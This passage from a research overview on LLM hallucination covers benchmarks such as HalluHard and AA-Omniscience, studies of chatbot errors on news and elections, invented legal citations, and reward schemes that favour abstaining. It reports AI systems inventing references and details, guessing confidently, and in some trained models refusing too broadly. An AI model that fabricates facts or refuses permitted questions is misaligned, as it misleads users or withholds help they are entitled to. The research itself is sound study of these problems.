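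HalluHard is designed to remain difficult for models with search. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. The model being tested sees the whole conversation at each turn, including its own mistakes, and must cite sources for its factual claims.

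A judging program takes five claims from each response, searches for each cited source and reads its full text where possible, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source does not exist, if its details are wrong, or if it does not support the claim. In programming, where citations are rare, the program instead checks for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and a response fails if it contains even one. The average over the four subjects therefore combines the share of failed claims in three subjects with the share of failed responses in programming.

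The table gives Fan and colleagues' hallucination rates for the two models they tested with and without search, published in February 2026.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
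| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly on legal questions and Claude's rose on programming.

Search mainly fixed the references. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose source did not support the content was still 51.6%, down from 73.8%. This was partly because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they described papers whose full text they had not read. A person who did this in an essay would be bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, but the models may have cited these papers because the prompt required citations. Fan and colleagues also found that models abstained much more often on short factual questions than in these long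 answers.

Errors can carry over from one turn to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, and hallucination rates rose over the conversation in the subjects that required citations. They fell in programming, perhaps because the follow-up questions became narrower.

This benchmark counts a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the claims were false. Fan and colleagues also compared the benchmark's judge with two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims from ten responses. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of judgements about content, where most of the failures occur. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgements, so some of the disagreement comes from claims that are hard to judge. Small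 differences between models on this benchmark may therefore mean little.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience to measure both what a model knows and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or removes any that are ambiguous, too easy or tied to one document. For example, it narrowed a contract law question by specifying that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020, and removed a question asking for the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation.

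Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than getting the answer wrong. Another language model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, so 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The two main measures are:

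hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

Partly correct answers count in the denominator of the first fraction but not the numerator, so a more lenient grader would lower a model's hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. The choice of grader can affect scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its general index of model ability in August, scores on the updated tests rose slightly.

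In the original results from November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%.

Scores are now much higher. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. The table lists the accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), along with shares calculated from them. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy is calculated from its net score and hallucination rate.

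| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had a rate of 50% at maximum effort. The rates of these four leading models ranged from 4% to 50%.

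*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a different rate for Carbon, 4.2% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, but does not state an effort setting. The 11% from Artificial Analysis is for the same version at high effort, so the benchmark version does not explain the difference. Voss describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and Carbon had the second lowest, at 11%. The 4.2% is therefore probably Argon's rate, attributed to Carbon by mistake.

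In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15% on the original questions, also at high effort. A month later, with the easy questions removed, it was 4%. Their removal doesn't obviously explain such a large drop, because the rate depends only on questions that a model fails to answer correctly. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly moved, from 51% to 50%. Something about Argon or the way it ran may also have changed, so its two rates are not a reliable before-and-after comparison.

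When a benchmark's questions are public, models may have trained on the answers. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of its questions, and across 86 models, net scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower than on the private ones. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain the differences between models.

### Similar ability, different rates of guessing

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 score about the same on Artificial Analysis' general index, at 60 and 59 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Yet on version 1.1 of the factual benchmark, Opus gave a false answer to half of the questions it did not get right, and Carbon to about one in nine. This rate can also differ greatly between models from the same company. GPT-6 Astra reduced OpenAI's rate at maximum effort from 92% to 51%, with only a modest gain in accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

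All these models were first trained to predict the next token, so the pretraining objective alone cannot explain such differences. Post-training is the most likely cause, though developers publish too little about it for outsiders to be sure. Neither learning to predict text nor reaching a particular level of ability therefore makes a high rate of guessing unavoidable.

The results also count against indifference of the output, at least for Carbon. Setting aside partly correct answers, Carbon attempted about 63% of the questions and got about 93% of those right. If it had abstained at random, it would have got about 93% of the rest right too. This is hard to believe, because no model on the leaderboard at the start of November had an accuracy above 68%. Carbon must have abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong, so whether it answered depended on something related to whether its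 answer would be true. The same calculation for Opus gives 79%, which is weaker evidence because it is closer to 68%.

That something could be familiarity with the subject. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and research papers and others about invented ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, whereas an obscure real one leaves enough to prompt a guess. As with the missing birthdays, a model could abstain just by recognising that the subject is unfamiliar.

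A high hallucination rate is harder to interpret. Models A and B could be the same model with different thresholds for answering. If Model A withheld its 36 least confident answers, and 15 of those were right and 21 wrong, it would have 40 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 54 abstentions, the same as Model B. Its knowledge and its ability to recognise its mistakes would be unchanged. AA-Omniscience's prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident but doesn't say how confident, so each model's threshold depends partly on how it interprets the instruction.

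A model can have a high hallucination rate even if it always decides whether to answer based on its confidence. Suppose it answers whenever it is more than 50% confident, and it has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. It will give all 100, and if it is well calibrated, 40 will be wrong. Its hallucination rate on those questions will be 100% because it abstained on none of them. A model that has learned a popular misconception will also state it with confidence, which raises the rate even though the model's training text supports the claim. To distinguish these cases from indifference to truth, testers would need to know the model's confidence in each answer it gave or withheld, but AA-Omniscience grades only the answers.

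## False statements in everyday and professional use

AA-Omniscience tests models on fixed facts without web access. In everyday use, people ask chatbots about this week's news, a registration deadline or case law. The chatbot often searches the web first, and the right answer may have changed recently or depend on where the person lives. Studies of this kind of use report high failure rates, but many of the failures are not hallucinations.

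For a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and assessed more than 3,000 answers. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common was poor sourcing (31% of answers), followed by factual inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

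The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, in which 45 of its journalists assessed answers to 100 questions and found significant problems in 51% of the answers (The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*). The drop to 45% in the later study is weak evidence of improvement, because that study covered many more broadcasters and 14 languages. In a study by Forum AI, four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of their answers about elections, but only about 36% of those answers contained a factual error (Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026)).

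A chatbot can mislead someone by inventing a fact, giving outdated information, leaving out a necessary qualification, or repeating a falsehood from a source. These failures differ in what they imply about whether the chatbot is indifferent to truth.

### Old information and missing qualifications

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. For 22 of the questions, its staff judged by hand whether the answers were accurate, up to date, consistent, open about sources and uncertainty, and balanced on civic topics. The charity's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that models answered many of the questions accurately and that none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. However, some models gave old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied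 throughout it.

Someone who gives last year's figure in good faith is mistaken rather than bullshitting, and the same could be true of a model whose training data or search results are old. The error would be better evidence of indifference to truth if the model could tell that such facts often change but stated the figure without a caveat. Researchers could test this by comparing how often a model hedges about facts that change and facts that don't.

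A missing qualification is harder to interpret. A model may give someone in Scotland the English rule because it never learned the Scottish one. If it gives the Scottish rule correctly when asked about it directly, it had the information and left it out. This omission resembles the paltering that Liang and colleagues measured, but a preference for short answers could also produce it.

Full Fact also found a few clearly inconsistent answers. Asking a question repeatedly can expose guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. But a chatbot with web search may change its answer because it found a different page.

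Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The researchers asked common questions exactly as Google's autocomplete worded them. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date on a stated fact. They judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

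One in three of these answers from Claude was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four from Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. The announcement does not give the size of the October sample, so it is hard to judge how precise these rates are. In Spanish, getting no answer was a more common problem. The services refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of the Spanish questions about voting, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

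The 13.9% combines outdated information with other errors. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports them separately. Of the answers to its general questions in English, 6% were outdated, 6% were inaccurate and 16% were incomplete or unclear. ISD chose its states partly because their election rules had changed recently or might soon change, so outdated information was probably more common there than elsewhere.

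States United's *AI and Elections* describes answers from ChatGPT and Google AI as increasingly accurate but still incomplete and inconsistent. CyberScoop reports that the error rates of two models fell to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT who was running in the primaries for governor, its list was incomplete 88.9% of the time.

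### Repeating a false source

On 20 October 2026, Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data. The researchers running the voting test had been collecting AI answers since July, so they could check how far the invented polls had spread. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that Wedgewood's figures appeared in 869 of 151,872 answers, covering 15 of the 63 races the researchers followed. None of the answers cited Wedgewood's own website, and the figures came mostly through sites that collect polls from many firms. For the races in Georgia, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and none that the researchers reviewed cast doubt on the pollster.

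This is poor evidence that the models are indifferent to truth. The New York Times and other organisations that collect polls had also accepted the figures. A cautious reader might have noticed that the firm had almost no track record, but most people who looked up a race on a well-known polling site would have repeated the same number in good faith.

Web search can also lead a chatbot to answer questions it would once have declined. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims in circulation. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while refusals fell from 31% to zero (The Decoder). If the remaining answers all corrected the claim, corrections rose from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that web access and fewer refusals made the chatbots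 more accurate on some prompts.

Fewer refusals explain only part of the increase. In 2024, the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 18 of every 69 answers they gave, or 26%. If that proportion had stayed the same once they answered everything, 26% of answers would have been false, not 35%. The other 9 percentage points could come from unreliable websites, or the questions the chatbots used to refuse may have been harder than the rest.

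NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports better results, with chatbots correctly debunking false narratives about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely than search engines to spread the falsehoods uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The choice of false claims affects such figures, so the two tests do not establish a trend.

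Full Fact tested how chatbots respond when a correction becomes available. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about doubtful claims just before publishing fact checks, and asked again afterwards. Several chatbots changed a wrong answer to a right one, often citing the new article. For example, Grok and one Gemini model correctly said that an image of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, was AI-generated, but two other Gemini models still called it real. Grok also withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

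These corrections show that a chatbot's answers can depend on the evidence it finds, so it can also spread falsehoods when that evidence is false. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly said there were no such reports. It then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

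### Invented references and other details

Invented details bear more directly on indifference to truth, because they may have no source. Researchers at Deakin University in Australia asked ChatGPT to write six literature reviews on depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. They then checked the 176 references, as Mallett (2025) reports in *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*.

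| Result of the check | References | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The work did not exist | 35 | 19.9% |
| The work existed but the reference had errors | 64 | 36.4% |
| The reference was correct | 77 | 43.8% |

The headline combines the first two rows, since ChatGPT invented only about a fifth of the references. Errors in the others included wrong dates, page numbers and DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers). ChatGPT supplied DOIs for more than 94% of the invented works, and 64% of those DOIs led to real papers on unrelated subjects. A reader who checked only that the link worked could therefore mistake the reference for a real one. Mallett does not say which version of ChatGPT the researchers used, and the result may not apply to later versions.

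A model might include invented references in a literature review because it cannot distinguish references it remembers from ones it is making up. A different model might have an internal signal that it is making a reference up but supply it anyway, because the user asked for a review with citations. Only the second model would show indifference to truth. The two cannot be distinguished from the list of references alone, though asking the model separately whether each work exists would help.

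Language models also made things up in Full Fact's test of doubtful claims. Of the 33 entries in its list of errors made before publication, 27 concern images or videos. Many of these answers accepted a convincing fake, as people do, but others added invented details. ChatGPT, when asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, said that it matched footage of a residential fire in Tel Aviv, and gave an Israeli news outlet, a street and a date in October 2024.

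OpenAI responded that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts and not the images or videos themselves. If ChatGPT could not see the video, that would explain why it failed to recognise Glasgow. But the answer would then be stronger evidence of indifference, because ChatGPT could have said that it could not view the video. ChatGPT may also have searched, found a real report of a fire in Tel Aviv, and wrongly matched it to the video.

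### Why counts of cases give no error rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known record of invented references in professional work. His public database lists court decisions in cases where someone relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By 10 October 2026, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026).

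The nearly fifteenfold increase in 16 months could have happened even if models did not invent citations more often. If lawyers used AI to prepare ten times as many court documents, and the share with an invented citation fell by half, the number of documents with invented citations would still rise fivefold. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many documents lawyers prepared with AI and how many invented citations nobody noticed.

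Better detection could also raise the count. eDiscovery Today doubts this explanation because people have not also found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges and opposing lawyers mostly check documents in current cases, so they could have become better at detecting invented citations without rechecking old cases.

Charlotin explains that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database does not cover every fake citation and includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Each case also involves a person who submitted the document, usually without checking it, so some of the indifference to truth in these cases is human.

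Researchers who test a fixed set of questions can calculate an error rate because they know how many answers they checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieved documents before answering. Full Fact, which tested doubtful claims, reported only a count of 39 major errors in five months, not the total number of questions. Some of the 39 entries cover wrong answers from several models.

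Even a reliable error rate does not show how often people receive false answers, because that also depends on what they ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates from a one-week sample that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concern elections or voting. Claude's error rate of one in three applies to only some of those conversations.

### The model and the product around it

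A chatbot combines a model with other software, which may include a search tool, standing instructions from the developer and filters. Testing the whole product shows what users receive, but not which part caused an error. Researchers often run their tests through a developer interface (API) instead, which can leave out parts of the product.

Companies raised this objection to both Full Fact's test and the voting test. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the voting test through an API. The researchers replied that they had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar (Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026)). Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI criticised NPR's reporting on a separate experiment, in which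 journalists pressed chatbots to recommend candidates.

Google said that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when it tested them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, and by then Full Fact had published its corrections, so a chatbot with web search could find them. The errors were also not limited to the older models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models tested, appears in seven of the 33 entries from before publication.

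Product settings can also make a model seem more reliable than it is. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a plan for ChatGPT to display voting information from the organisation Democracy Works when Americans ask how to vote. A correct deadline displayed this way would help the voter, but it would not show that the model could have given the deadline correctly without that source or had checked its own answer.

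Researchers could identify what the model contributes by asking the same questions with search on and off and saving every page the chatbot retrieves. If a false statement appears on one of those pages, the model probably copied it; otherwise, the model may have learned it in training or made it up. The records of the Wedgewood polls allow part of this check. At least 797 of the 869 answers cited one or more of eight polling sites, and the firm did not publish its first poll until June 2026. Nearly all the false figures therefore probably came from search rather than pretraining.

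## Scoring and rewards that favour admitting ignorance

On most benchmarks, a model that says "I don't know" when unsure scores lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why hallucinations survive post-training. Their bound on pretraining errors applies to base models, and developers could later remove many of these errors by training a model to abstain. But developers usually compare models by the share of questions they answer correctly, which gives no credit for abstaining.

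### Why guessing scores better

If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, then an answer with probability q of being right earns q points on average. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining whenever q is above zero. Even a random guess at an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, mark responses as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates responses from 1 to 10, and the instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair response containing a hallucination. Four of the ten use language models as graders, which may sometimes mark a wrong guess as correct.

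Some benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience, penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing. They add that web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better whenever a search finds nothing useful.

A benchmark affects a model only through the people who use its scores to choose training data, methods and versions. The argument therefore depends on how much weight developers give to accuracy. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that some developers already give weight to other things.

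### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions of existing benchmarks. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability q of being right is then worth, on average,

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

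This is positive when q is above t and negative when below, so the best policy is to answer exactly when confidence exceeds the threshold. The table shows the expected score for an answer held with 60% confidence.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average value of the answer | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
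| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The September 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but this is a misprint, and the version in Nature uses 3.

Many exams for people penalise wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model does best under some scoring rules and a bold model under others. Once it is stated, a single policy, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, is best under all of them. Testers can check for behavioural calibration by comparing a model's accuracy and errors at several thresholds, without asking it for a numerical confidence.

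*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead tested products that answer questions from a collection of documents, and kept the scoring rule secret to measure how often the products abstain by default. The rule subtracted four points for each error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. Keeping the rule secret is closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be.

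For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects whether a simple method of reducing hallucinations looks worthwhile. A model answers a question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The table shows average scores on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions when the prompt did not mention scoring.

| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, with check | Right minus wrong, one answer | Right minus wrong, with check |
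| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when the scoring deducted a point for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

Stating the rule in the prompt also changed the models' behaviour. In one condition, the researchers told the models that abstaining would earn half as much as a right answer. This makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, as a one-point penalty for errors does. Without the check, Grok 4's score for right answers minus wrong ones rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 to make its best guess every time, its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, so it had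 apparently been withholding some right answers. The models still guessed too much at thresholds of 75% and 90%, which are equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four had negative scores at these thresholds, so they would have done better by never answering.

With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score even when errors carried no penalty. But in that condition the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the result does not show that a model can abstain more without losing accuracy.

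OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted parts of this approach. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's model behaviour specification ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, though it assigns no numbers. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that subtracts a point for each error. This doesn't show which rewards either company uses in training. The published experiments on such rewards mostly use small open models, although researchers at Meta and ByteDance ran several of them.

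### Training a model to abstain

Early attempts to make models more factual often trained them on correct answers. This can backfire if the model lacks the knowledge behind those answers, because it may learn to answer confidently anyway. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers to questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark. The model's share of wrong answers across four benchmarks rose from 53.1% to 75.2%.

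Refusal tuning changes the example answers a model is trained on. In Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning, the model answered each training question 256 times. If none of its answers was right, they replaced the example answer with "I don't know", then fine-tuned the model on the revised examples. This reduced wrong answers to 33.5%, but also right answers from 32.1% to 19.9%. The model had learned to refuse too broadly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it abstained 91.3% of the time, although the original model had solved 83.0%.

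Wei and colleagues' method uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained another model with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. Responses not included in the table's figures are abstentions.

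| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| Refusal tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

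Rewarding only right answers almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the grading argument. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half compared with the original model, but accuracy was 6 to 8 percentage points lower than with the reward for right answers alone. Without documents, the model trained with the three-way reward was right on about 60% of the questions it attempted, compared with 37% for the model that always answered, so it was mostly abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

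Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and *a* for abstaining. Answering then has the higher expected reward when the probability *q* of being correct is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for *a*, which set the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG with documents, the model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions as *a* rose, and its wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%.

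They conclude that the neutral reward gives the best balance, because it scores 37.2 on right answers minus wrong ones, compared with 34.7 for the reward of 0.5. But that score, like the neutral reward, gives nothing for abstaining. If each abstention earned half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score about 51.6 and the neutral one about 49.2. The best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which training cannot determine.

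The reward for abstaining can instead be adjusted to each question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this by using the model's several attempts at a question as a sign of its confidence. The method preserved accuracy but was only a modest improvement, doing better than the fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets.

### One model for every threshold

A model trained with a fixed threshold suits only one level of risk. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model for all levels. They put a random threshold in each training prompt and used Kalai and colleagues' penalty as the reward. But the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it refused too much even when told to guess.

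*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to a detail of the training algorithm, GRPO. For each question, GRPO generates a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a group contains four wrong answers and four abstentions. At a threshold of 0.5, the reward is −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 for the wrong answers and +1 for the abstentions. At a threshold of 0.9, the rewards are −9 and 0, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are again −1 and +1. The division cancels the larger penalty, and the model receives the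 same correction at both thresholds. The size of the penalty can make a difference only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division. The penalties at high thresholds could then dominate training, so the researchers scaled down the rewards for those thresholds as training went on. Multiplying every reward at one threshold by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

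They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% requested. When the model had to answer everything, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training. The earlier attempt therefore failed because of its training method, not because of a limit on what one model can learn.

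### Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how confident it is, leaving the user to decide what to do with the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this by subtracting a Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer. If the model states confidence c, its reward is

1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer, and −c² for a wrong one.

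Let q be the true probability that the answer is right. The average reward is q[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − q)c², which simplifies to

q² − (c − q)².

Only the second term depends on the stated confidence c, and it is zero when c equals q, so reporting the true probability is optimal. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 100% earns 0.20, and stating 30% earns 0.27. The first term rewards accuracy, because a model that reports q earns q² on average and does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

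Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other penalties for miscalibration leave this loophole open even when combined with a reward for right answers. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores zero.

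Wu and colleagues show that Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to the threshold penalties. Multiplying the threshold rewards by (1 − t) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Suppose a model that states confidence c is treated as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at the rest. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its reward is c − c²/2 if the answer is right and −c²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives that reward. Training a model to state its confidence accurately is therefore equivalent to rewarding it for choosing well between answering and abstaining across all thresholds.

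Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They tested the model on those questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
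| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The penalty nearly eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. Training with the penalty also improved calibration on other subjects, but the average error there was still large, at 21 points, and the resulting model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

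Confidence in a whole answer is less useful when the answer is long. Wu and colleagues therefore had a model state its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution, although they could reward it only for the final result. Multiplying the confidences for ten steps at 80% each gives an overall confidence of 11%. The 11% could be about right for the whole solution even if 80% was far too high for each step. Using the lowest step confidence as the overall confidence worked better for individual steps, since it encouraged the model to identify the weakest one.

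### What should count as success

A model can achieve a low rate of wrong answers by refusing every question, so a better test checks both the questions it answers and those it declines. At least a share t of its answers should be right, where t is the threshold for answering. If forced to answer the questions it declined, it should get less than a share t of them right, a condition that Wu and colleagues include to catch over-refusal. The model should also be as accurate as an ordinarily trained one when told to guess.

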